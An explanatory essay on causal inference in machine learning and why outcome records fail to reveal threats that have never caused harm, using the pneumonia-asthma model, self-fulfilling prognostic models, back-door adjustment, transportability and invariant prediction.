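# Causal Reasoning in Machine Learning and the Detection of Threats That Have Never Caused Harm

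## What prediction, causation and a threat without a record mean

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to data, whereas in older methods programmers wrote the rules by hand. Most systems in practical use are predictive models. An algorithm processes many past cases with known outcomes and produces a function that guesses the outcome of a new case from its observed features. Banks use such models to guess which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to guess which patients will get worse. Causal reasoning, by contrast, is about what an action or event would bring about, including actions that nobody has yet taken.

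The difference matters most for threats that have done no damage so far, because a system that learns from outcomes has no bad ones to learn from. The operator of a new kind of reactor has no meltdowns to study, whereas a bank has thousands of defaults. *The Problems of Philosophy* (Russell, 1912) describes a similar problem, in which a chicken expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, until the day he wrings its neck. Everything the chicken had observed supported its expectation, and more feedings would have strengthened it. Russell thought a more refined view of how nature repeats itself would have helped the chicken, which roughly means that it needed to know why the man was feeding it.

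### How a predictive model learns

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes the standard method for medical researchers. Each patient has a set of measurements (the features X) and a condition (the outcome Y). The algorithm searches a family of candidate functions for the one whose predictions f(X) come closest to Y. A loss function measures how far off a prediction is, for example by the squared difference (Y − f(X))². Ideally the algorithm would minimise the average loss over every patient the model will ever be used on, but nobody has that data, so it minimises the average over the training examples. A flexible function can fit those examples closely and still fail on new people, which statisticians call overfitting. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set and measure the error there.

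A low error on held-out cases is good but limited evidence that a model will predict new cases well. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the test error estimates the error on new cases. The test cases must not have been used to build the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, meaning a stable mix in which each type of case has a set frequency. The estimate then holds for new cases from the same mix. Dockès and colleagues mention a 2017 contest to predict lung cancer from chest scans, where the people scanned were all smokers without recent pneumonia. They doubt that the winning model was ready for hospitals, because in a broader population another disease might produce features that the model mistakes for cancer.

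The model's behavior on cases outside the mix is close to arbitrary. As *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) points out, training constrains a predictor only on points from the data distribution and cannot distinguish between predictors that agree there. Two models could have identical test scores but give opposite answers about a type of patient who never appears in the data, and no amount of testing on the same data would separate them. A common remedy is to give more weight to rare cases, but this requires at least a few such cases. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men, which reweighting cannot make representative of both sexes.

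The records of a threat that has never caused harm contain no harmful outcomes. If 10,000 past cases all ended safely, a function that returns "safe" for every input has zero loss on both the training and test data. The usual measures of a detector also fail. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines the detection rate as the probability that a predictor flags a case, given that the case is positive. If the data contain no positive cases, measuring that rate means dividing zero by zero. So nobody can use the records to train a detector for the threat in the ordinary way, or to check whether someone else's detector works.

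### Seeing, doing and imagining

People rarely want a prediction for its own sake. The purpose of prediction, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* puts it, is almost always decision making, and a decision changes something. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a classification of questions around this point. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, distinguishes three levels:

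- Association, or seeing. What does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- Intervention, or doing. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Counterfactuals, or imagining. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache, or would it have gone anyway?

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions are usually about the future, while counterfactual questions are about past events.

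Ordinary predictive models learn associations, which is enough for many purposes. A fever helps a doctor find an illness whether the fever is a cause or a consequence. But Pearl argues that sales data alone cannot show what will happen if a shop doubles a price, because earlier price rises took place under particular market conditions and customers may react differently this time. In his view, a bigger dataset or a better training objective does not change this as long as the system only optimises some property of the data it has observed.

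A diagram with three variables makes the difference exact. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether the patient survives, and Z some trait of the patient that affects both. The diagram has three arrows: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Z is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and it would make the two correlate even if the drug did nothing at all. A structural causal model turns the diagram into equations, one for each variable:

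- Z = f₁(chance)
- X = f₂(Z, chance)
- Y = f₃(X, Z, chance)

Each "chance" term stands for whatever influences its variable from outside the diagram. An intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the second equation with X = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. On the diagram this erases the arrow from Z to X, because the patient's traits no longer affect who gets the drug. A counterfactual keeps only the values of the chance terms that fit what actually happened to a patient, then reruns the equations with a different X.

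Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented hospital in which seeing and doing give opposite answers. Z is a natural resistance to the disease, which one patient in four has. The doctors prescribe mainly for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop, so 86% of resistant patients end up with the drug against 10% of the others. Resistant patients who take it always survive, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive. From these figures follow two quite different comparisons:

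| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: survival among patients treated as their doctors chose | 74% | 32% |
| Doing: survival if every patient were treated alike | 25% | 40% |

A predictive model fitted to this hospital's records would correctly link the drug to survival and predict well for held-out patients from the same wards. But a health official who gave the drug to everyone because of this link would cause many deaths. Counterfactuals calculated from the equations show that the doctors were choosing well whom to treat. If the untreated patients had taken the drug, about 2% of those who died would have lived, and about 89% of those who survived would have died.

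If the doctors in this hospital never gave the drug to a patient without resistance, the drug would be a threat without a record. Every treated patient in the records would survive and the drug would look entirely safe, yet giving it to everyone would still kill three patients in four. The records would not show this danger because they would include no treated patients without resistance, just as the men-only dataset includes no women.

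Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a technical sense of "almost all", data from one level leave questions at the higher levels open. There are ways around this, each with a drawback. One is to add assumptions, for instance about which arrows a diagram lacks. In Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, Pearl describes the field as a set of tools for deciding which extra assumptions a causal claim needs. Another is to know the mechanisms, as physicists often do, and compute or simulate what an action would cause. A third is to try the action and record the result. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits, algorithms that learn by choosing among options and observing the payoffs, at the level of intervention for this reason. Experimenting works for advertisements, but with a serious threat the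 experiment may cause the very harm it is meant to help prevent.

### Four ways to have no bad outcome on record

"It has never caused harm" can be true for several unrelated reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly. Four kinds of threat are worth keeping apart:

- *Prevented harm* is a danger that looks safe in the records because precautions were always taken: asthma can appear to protect pneumonia patients if doctors rush every asthmatic to intensive care.
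- A *latent flaw* is a defect that is present in a system but has never been triggered, or never with harm: a programming error may sit in widely used software for years until someone sends it an unusual input.
- A threat *unseen in degree* is of a known kind but stronger than any in the data: a weather model may face a hurricane more violent than every storm it was trained on.
- A threat *unseen in kind* works by a mechanism absent from the data: nothing in the chicken's many mornings of feeding resembled slaughter.

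When a precaution has prevented a harm, we do not know what would happen without the precaution. This is a question about an intervention, the kind causal inference was developed to answer, and more records of the same careful practice will not help answer it. Answering it requires finding a place where the precaution lapsed, running an experiment, or making assumptions about how the harm comes about.

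Investigators are much better placed to find a latent flaw, because they can examine the defective thing itself. Engineers can read the code, test it with inputs that no user has tried, or run a simulator through conditions that have not yet occurred. Sometimes existing records also contain a warning in data other than outcomes. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986 when a seal in a booster rocket failed. Hot gas had eroded such seals and leaked past them on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that officials took the safe returns as evidence of safety. The design did not allow for erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong, even if the shuttle returned. He added that the absence of an earlier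 catastrophe does not guarantee that a danger will cause none the next time "unless it is completely understood". A model trained only on flight outcomes would have repeated the officials' mistake, but comparing the seals with their design would have exposed it.

A threat unseen in degree is a more severe version of events that have already occurred, so predicting it from them depends on whether the pattern among them continues. Sometimes it does, because the same physics governs mild and severe events, but it can also break, as when a material bends a little further under each load and then snaps. Even plentiful data on the mild events may not show which will happen, so a modeller needs either a reason to trust the pattern or comparable severe events from somewhere else.

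Threats of a kind never seen before are the hardest to detect, because there are no weaker versions to extrapolate from and perhaps no defective object to inspect. Detection then depends on noticing that something looks unlike the past or on using knowledge from outside the dataset. Any farmer, for example, would know why the chicken was being fed, which the chicken could not learn from its own experience.

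The farmer's knowledge also shows that these labels depend on the data an observer has. The same event can be unprecedented for one observer and routine for another, so a claim that a system predicted an unprecedented threat is hard to assess without knowing what data the system already had. A threat can also belong to more than one of the four kinds. The shuttle seals had a latent flaw, and Feynman worried that it might next appear with "even wider deviations", which would also make it a threat unseen in degree.

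### Noticing, judging and estimating

Descriptions of systems that "detect unknown threats" often fail to separate three tasks: recognizing that something is unfamiliar, judging whether it is dangerous, and estimating how likely it is.

Software can detect unfamiliar events without a record of harm, as long as it has a record of what is usual. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, described a product from the security company PatternEx that searches system data for events that are rare or unusual. People then label each event as benign or malicious, and the software learns from the labels, so the judgement about danger comes from people. Dangerous things can look familiar, as the man did to the chicken on its last morning, and unfamiliar things are often harmless, like a new printer on an office network.

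A system needs some link from an event to a harm before it can call the event dangerous, whether that link is a mechanism, a resemblance to past harms or a human verdict. It can have such a link and still have no estimate of how likely the harm is. Feynman compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The shuttle's managers were less well informed than a roulette player, who can count the chambers and calculate the odds before anyone is harmed. They had evidence of a danger but nothing comparable from which to calculate its probability.

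The chance that a case is dangerous also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Take a detector that flags 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones. If one case in ten is dangerous, about 92% of its alarms are correct. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 1% are correct, and users will probably learn to ignore the detector. For a threat that has never occurred, nobody can calculate from records how common dangerous cases are.

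## How outcome records can make a danger look safe

A well-known case of prevented harm comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia, which then caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions a year in the United States. Some of those patients could have recovered at home, at lower cost and usually in more comfort. Clinicians and computer scientists in Pittsburgh therefore tried to predict which patients were in danger of dying and which were safe to send home, using what a doctor can find out when a patient arrives.

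### Asthma and pneumonia

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts picked 46 variables that might be relevant to survival, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The team fitted eight models to 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights, a program that searched for if-then rules, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability.

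About 11% of the patients died. To compare the models, the team had each one pick the patients it rated most likely to survive, then counted how many of those died. When each of the eight models picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those picked died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other across the range the team examined. The team estimated that showing a real difference between logistic regression and any other model would have taken at least 27,000 patients, and over two million in one comparison.

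On another of the project's datasets, the neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the neural networks and 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the project judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

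The reason was a rule that the if-then program had found: patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals would have admitted most such patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, this care worked so well that asthma patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because a model rated them low risk would have deprived them of the care that kept their death rate down.

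The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it was a judgement, not based on an analysis of who got which treatment. The 46 variables did not include treatment, so the records could not have confirmed or refuted it. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides from a talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. This would change how dangerous the rule was, because patients who came early would keep that advantage even if a doctor sent them home, but would lose the whole benefit of intensive care.

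The dataset also had a bigger gap, which affected every patient, not just those with asthma. It contained only people in hospital, although the question was whom to treat at home. Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, make the same point about the rule-finding program, so they call its two predictions "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "treat at home" and "admit". In the version closest to what the clinicians wanted, the program labelled 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. That is an excellent result for hospital patients, but it is evidence about home treatment only if the assumption holds.

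### How an interpretable model exposed the rule

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients two decades later with a kind of model that people can read. It adds up separate curves, one for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each curve shows how many points a feature adds to or subtracts from a patient's score, and a final step converts the total to a probability. The model was slightly more accurate than the others fitted to these data, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma term was negative, so the old pattern was visible in the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care.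 *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a later set of slides by Caruana (2022), adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list.

An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk. The project could also have corrected its neural networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients. But the team worried about patterns it could not see. If pregnant women also got especially careful treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

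Inspecting the model is a limited safeguard. The asthma term learned from the records is negative, but the right value can't be calculated from those records, so an expert has to decide how much to correct it. The doctors also found the rule odd only because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, and without that knowledge they might have taken the same curve for a discovery.

Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die under the care they normally get, which is an observational question. A doctor deciding whether to withhold that care is asking about the effect of an intervention.

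### Two explanations for the same records

Invented numbers make it easier to see what is missing. Suppose a hospital gives every pneumonia patient with asthma intensive care, and 5% of them die. It treats everyone else on an ordinary ward, and 10% of them die. Here are two causal accounts of this hospital:

| | Asthma, intensive care | No asthma, ward | Asthma, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the records | 5% | 10% | no cases |
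| If intensive care protects asthma patients | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| If intensive care makes no difference to them | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Both accounts fit the records perfectly. Written as structural causal models, they share an equation for who has asthma and an equation that assigns care (intensive if the patient has asthma, the ward if not). Their equations for death differ only for asthma patients on the ward, and the records contain none because the care equation sends every asthma patient to intensive care. Ten million more records from this hospital would make the estimates of 5% and 10% more precise and would still leave the last column empty. But if the hospital moved its next 1,000 asthma patients to the ward, 250 of them would die under one account and 50 under the other.

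The records lack positivity, the condition that every action being compared was taken for every kind of case. In symbols, P(action = a | case type = z) must be greater than zero for each action a being compared and each case type z that occurs. Here P(ward | asthma) is zero, so the records contain no death rate for asthma patients on the ward.

The records do limit what the hospital's overall death rate could be if every patient went to the ward. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma. Deaths among the other patients would equal 9% of all patients, and deaths among asthma patients would add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the overall death rate would be between 9% and 19%. The death rate among asthma patients themselves could be anything from 0% to 100%. A policy change that looks tolerable on average can therefore put a rare group in great danger.

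Positivity can also fail partially. If only three of 10,000 asthma patients had been sent to the ward, their death rate could be calculated, but a rate from so few patients would be almost useless. The three would probably also be unusual, since a doctor who broke the hospital's rule presumably had a reason, such as a very mild infection.

### When the records cover every action

It would be convenient if filling the empty column were always enough, but it is not. Let X be the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y simply copy X. The records show X = Y = 1 half the time and X = Y = 0 the other half. Now take another system in which nobody sees the coin, and both X and Y copy it. The records are identical. Both values of X occur in plenty, so no action is missing, yet the effect of setting X to 1 is different:

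- If Y copies X, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1.
- If both copy a hidden coin, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2, because forcing X does nothing to the coin that determines Y.

A barometer and a storm are related through a common cause. Falling air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, but pushing the needle by hand will not make it rain.

The records still narrow the possible effect of setting X to 1. In half the cases X was already 1, so the intervention would have changed nothing, and Y was 1 in all of them. The records don't show what Y would have been in the other half under the intervention. The probability that Y = 1 under the intervention must therefore be between 1/2 and 1, and it is 1/2 in one of the two systems and 1 in the other. The records can't narrow the range in this way for the asthma patients, because none of them was ever on the ward.

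The coins illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, by which data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the higher levels. Whatever model produces the data, there is almost always another that produces exactly the same observations but gives a different result for at least one intervention.

"Almost always" has a technical meaning here. If each model is a point in a space whose coordinates are probabilities, the exceptions to the theorem take up zero volume in that space, much as a line on a page has zero area. An exception needs its probabilities to have exactly the right values. For example, if a drug saves everyone who takes it and everyone without it dies, experiments settle the counterfactuals too, since every treated survivor would have died untreated. But if the survival rates are 99.9% and 0.1%, we cannot tell from experiments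 whether the few untreated survivors would also have survived on the drug. We also cannot infer from the zero volume how often exceptions occur in nature.

The theorem is more limited than it may seem. A system trained only on observations might still arrive at the right causal model, although nobody could confirm this from the observations. A range like the one for the coins can be narrow enough to base a decision on. The remedies already mentioned, such as experiments and added assumptions, are also still available. With a diagram of which variables affect which, an analyst can often use observations alone to calculate the effect of an action that nobody deliberately tried.

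### Adjusting for a confounder

The standard calculation of this kind is back-door adjustment. Return to the diagram with a confounder Z that affects both a treatment X and an outcome Y, where X also affects Y. The probability of any combination of values is a product of one factor per variable:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

An intervention on X removes the factor P(x | z). Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the general version of this step under the name of the truncated factorisation formula. Adding up what remains over all values of Z gives the adjustment formula:

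P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

An ordinary prediction uses the same sum as adjustment, but with P(z | x) in place of P(z). It weights each type of patient by its share of the people who got the treatment, while adjustment uses its share of all patients. In the invented hospital where seeing and doing gave opposite answers, resistant patients made up 74% of those who took the drug but only 25% of patients overall. All the resistant patients who took the drug survived, and all the others who took it died. The predicted survival rate with the drug is therefore 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 0 = 74%, and the adjusted rate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 25%. Without the drug, the adjusted rate is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40%.

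The formula is valid only if the variables in Z meet certain conditions, mainly that they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a chain of arrows between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The other arrows can point in either direction. Such a chain can make X and Y correlate even if X has no effect on Y. Adjusting for a variable in the chain blocks it, unless that variable is a collider, which means that two arrows in the chain point into it. A chain with a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider, or for something it causes, can open it.

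Selecting cases by a variable has the same effect as adjusting for it, and this may have contributed to the asthma rule. Asthma and severe pneumonia presumably both make a doctor more likely to admit a patient, so admission is a collider. In a dataset of inpatients only, many people with asthma may have been admitted because of the asthma, with fairly mild pneumonia, while the others had to be quite ill to be admitted. Asthma would then look protective even if every inpatient received identical care. The size of this bias depends on how well the recorded findings capture severity.

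The variables in Z must also not be effects of X. An analyst who adjusts for a patient's temperature after treatment may remove part of the effect under study. This is easy to do by accident with the pneumonia records, because the findings in them were the most abnormal values from the first 48 hours in hospital, and treatment had presumably begun by then. Positivity must also hold within each value of Z, because the formula uses P(y | x, z) for every value z.

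The examples fail these conditions in different ways. In the hospital example, an analyst could record every confounder and still lack P(death | ward, asthma). In the coin example, the confounder is hidden. Recording it would not help, because X always matches the hidden coin, so positivity fails once the coin is known. If X matched the coin only 90% of the time, recording the coin would be enough to get the right answer.

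Analysts can check positivity by counting, at least for the variables they have recorded. They cannot confirm by counting that they have blocked every back-door path, because records with a hidden confounder may look exactly like records without one. The assumption that every back-door path is blocked is usually the most important extra assumption a causal claim needs, and someone has to argue for it from knowledge of how the hospital works.

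### Predictions that change their own evidence

The records discussed so far came from doctors who were not using the model. Once a hospital acts on the model's predictions, the model affects who gets treated and therefore what later records contain. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that using a model this way can harm patients even when its predictions remain accurate.

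Their main example concerns radiotherapy that eases the last months of cancer patients. It has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for those expected to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it correctly predicts worse survival for fast-growing tumours. The hospital stops treating those patients. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping. These invented figures, with half the patients in each group, show what happens to the model's score:

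| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Out of every 1,000 patients, 100 more die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved because it now separates survivors from non-survivors better. The separation is better because the hospital has made the outcomes of the two groups of patients more different.

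Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if acting on it leaves some group worse off than under the old policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. They analyse a simple setting in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and the new policy depends on one yes-or-no feature. If treatment never makes the outcome worse, and the hospital treats those with the better predicted outcome, the model is always self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on the old data. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also arose without extreme treatment effects, and sometimes the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

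A falling AUC can also be good or bad news. Suppose a hospital that had treated nobody starts treating the patients a model flags as at high risk of a heart attack, and the treatment works. Fewer of the flagged patients have heart attacks, so the predictions look less accurate. Someone who monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives. In the pneumonia project, the hospitals had admitted everyone in the data. If a model had then sent asthma patients home, some of those labelled low risk would presumably have died. The AUC would have fallen because the model was causing harm, but the fall would have revealed the danger only after patients had died.

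In the paper's simple setting, a hospital can tell harm from benefit if it knows three facts: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether it previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the AUC went up or down. Real hospitals rarely start by treating everyone or no one, so the result is more useful as a warning about accuracy scores than as a test for harm.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive, so the check would raise an alarm. But it would also raise one over the successful heart treatment. The paper proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it cannot have changed the outcomes.

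The usual response to such an alarm is to retrain the model on recent data, which can make the problem worse. A retrained radiotherapy model would learn the 20% figure, which would look to the hospital like a stronger reason to withhold treatment. The new records would also contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the policy would have created a positivity gap that was not in the old data.

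Retraining can even make a model stop giving a warning that works. Say a model correctly predicts a 30% risk for some patients, doctors treat everyone above 10%, and the treatment cuts the risk to 5%. A model retrained on the records of these treated patients would predict a 5% risk for similar patients. Doctors would then stop treating them, and their risk would return to 30%. One defence is to record which predictions led to which treatments and to predict the risk without treatment, using older untreated cases if there are any.

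### Finding a harm that precautions have hidden

Recorded treatments are the easiest place to start. If the hospital in the invented example had noted where it treated each patient, a count would show that no asthma patient was ever on the ward. An analyst would then know that any prediction for such patients on the ward was a guess, though not that the ward was dangerous for them. A model fitted to the 46 pneumonia variables gave no such indication. Cooper and colleagues planned to go further and predict outcomes both at home and in hospital, using data from a separate study that followed patients treated in each setting. Because doctors had chosen who went home, those patients would tend to be healthier, and the analysis would have to adjust for severity.

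Randomising the treatment avoids that problem, because a coin toss does not depend on how ill a patient is. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to send pneumonia patients home at random, because some of them would be severely ill. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that some could consult the model and others could not. Such a trial would show whether patients do as well when doctors have the model. It would show less about why, and if doctors sensibly ignored the model's advice about asthma, the trial would not detect the danger in the model.

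Sometimes treatment varies without anyone planning it. Suppose that on some nights the intensive care unit is full and a fifth of asthma patients go to the ward instead. If intensive care makes no difference to them, the death rate among all asthma patients on those nights should stay at 5%. If it protects them as in the invented example, the rate should rise to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. An analyst can also work backwards from a rise of 4 percentage points, caused by moving a fifth of the patients, to infer that the ward adds 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points to the risk of those who moved.

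Statisticians call the shortage of beds an instrumental variable. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) explain that such a variable must affect the treatment, affect the outcome only through the treatment, and be unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. Nights when the unit is full may well break these rules. The unit might be full because of a bad flu season, when patients are sicker and nurses are overworked, and then deaths would rise even if the ward were harmless.

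All this works only if the precaution sometimes lapsed. If no asthma patient was ever treated on the ward, the hospital has no record of how such patients fare there, even if beds ran short. It might instead use data from a hospital where practice differs, provided the results carry over to its own patients, or rely on medical knowledge of how asthma makes pneumonia worse.

Measurements taken partway between cause and outcome may also reveal a danger, even where the precaution never failed. The eroded seals on the space shuttle were evidence of this kind. For pneumonia, the natural measurement is a patient's condition on arrival, before treatment has had time to work. If asthma patients arrived with much less oxygen in their blood than others, the danger would be visible even though nearly all of them recovered. If they arrived in better condition than others, that would support the idea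 that people with asthma survive more often partly because they seek help early. An analyst would still need to know how dangerous low oxygen is without intensive care. This can be estimated from the ward patients, but only if low oxygen is about as dangerous for people with asthma as for everyone else.

The choice of outcome matters for the same reason. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005) expanded the outcome from death alone to a wider class of bad outcomes. A patient who needed a ventilator and recovered counts as a success if the hospital records only deaths, but as a near miss if it also records ventilator use. Counting every intensive care admission as a bad outcome would not help, because the invented hospital sends all asthma patients there whether or not they need it.

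## Inferring the effects of untried actions and new settings

A hospital that has never treated asthma patients with pneumonia on an ordinary ward could ask another hospital that has, but the two hospitals' patients may differ. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl call this problem transportability, and worked out when an analyst can calculate an action's effect in one population from an experiment in another. Other researchers look for relationships that hold in every setting, extrapolate from mild actions to stronger ones, or train neural networks on millions of invented causal systems. Any of these methods can predict the effect of an action with no local record, but only under an assumption that analysts cannot fully check against the data.

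### Carrying an effect over to another population

Suppose that a new drug harmed 2% of the young patients and 10% of the old patients in a trial, and that 80% of the patients were young. Officials in a city where nobody has taken the drug want to know what would happen if everyone did. Only 30% of the city's people are young. The transport formula for this case is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

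Here y is harm, x is taking the drug, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks the city's population. The trial supplies the harm rate in each age group, and a census supplies each group's share of the city. The analyst multiplies each rate by the matching share and adds up the results:

- Trial: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- City: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

The output is a harm rate for a city that has never had a case. Officials who used the trial's 3.6% without adjusting it would have expected less than half the true harm.

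The sum looks like back-door adjustment, except that the rates come from one population and the weights from another. An analyst with hospital records instead of trial data can use P(y | x, z) for the rates if z blocks every back-door path between the drug and the harm.

The formula assumes that a treated person of a given age has the same risk in the trial and in the city. Suppose instead that every old person in the city takes a blood thinner, that no trial patient took one, and that the two drugs together harm 25% of old people. The real harm rate would then be 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 25% = 18.1%. Finding out who takes blood thinners would reveal the problem but not solve it, because no one in the trial took both drugs. The same problem arises if the city has people over 80 and the trial had none. Positivity fails for these groups, so the formula has no rate to use for them.

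The formula also fails if the drug itself changes z. Suppose z is blood pressure a week after treatment, rather than age. Measurements in the city would give the blood pressure of people who have not taken the drug, but the formula needs the blood pressure they would have after taking it.

Bareinboim and Pearl handle more complicated cases with a causal diagram. The analyst marks every variable whose equation may differ between the two populations, then applies a set of rules that either gives a valid formula or shows that none exists. Placing the marks requires knowledge of both populations. An analyst who didn't know about the blood thinner would leave out a mark and get the wrong formula from the rules.

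### Relationships that hold in every environment

Some methods compare data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, to try to find the part that carries over. Zuo and Wang (2026) give the usual definition in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. A set of features V is invariant if P_e(Y | V) = P_e′(Y | V) for every pair of environments e and e′, meaning that the probability of each outcome given the feature values is the same in every environment.

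Invariance across settings is a clue that a relationship is causal. Low air pressure helps to cause storms, so the chance of a storm at a given pressure should be about the same at every weather station. The chance of a storm at a given barometer reading may vary between stations, because some barometers may be badly calibrated. More generally, the equation for an outcome takes only its direct causes as inputs, so a change to any part of the system other than that equation doesn't alter the probability of the outcome given all its direct causes.

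Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this into a test. It takes a table of features and outcomes, with each case labeled by environment. It tests every subset of the features for invariance and keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. The result is a list, possibly empty, of features that are all direct causes, at a confidence level the user chooses. The method assumes that the outcome's own equation is the same in every environment. Its basic form also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome. The method is also slow, since 30 features have over a billion subsets.

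Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the search. It trains a model to transform the features so that the same final predictor is the best choice in every training environment. This suits data such as images, where no single pixel causes anything. The resulting model should keep working in a new environment if what stayed constant in training stays constant there too.

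A misleading feature can pass either test if its relationship with the outcome is the same in all the training environments. More records from those environments would not expose it. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, note that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major cases in which IRM fails. They also note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in extensive experiments on images that no method of this type, including IRM, systematically outperformed ordinary training.

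### Sixteen tasks in which causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt then tested more directly whether a model that uses only causes generalizes better to a new domain. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. In the diabetes task, the domains were groups of people of different races. They grouped the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they counted education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal", because diabetes can also change how people eat, and they classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They trained models on each group of features and tested them on a domain left out of training.

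In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature were more accurate than models trained on only the causal ones, both in the training domains and in the new one. The causal models' accuracy also fell by at least as much in the new domain. Predictions in new domains improved when models used the effects of the outcome as well as its causes. IRM and similar methods need at least two sizeable training domains, so they could be run on only eight of the tasks, where they did about as well as standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically, including invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or found features no better than the ones the researchers had picked.

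In two of the hospital tasks, the causal models could use only the 5 features, out of 7,491, that counted as clearly causal. But models using the wider "arguably causal" set, which had 1,445 features in those tasks, also performed worse.

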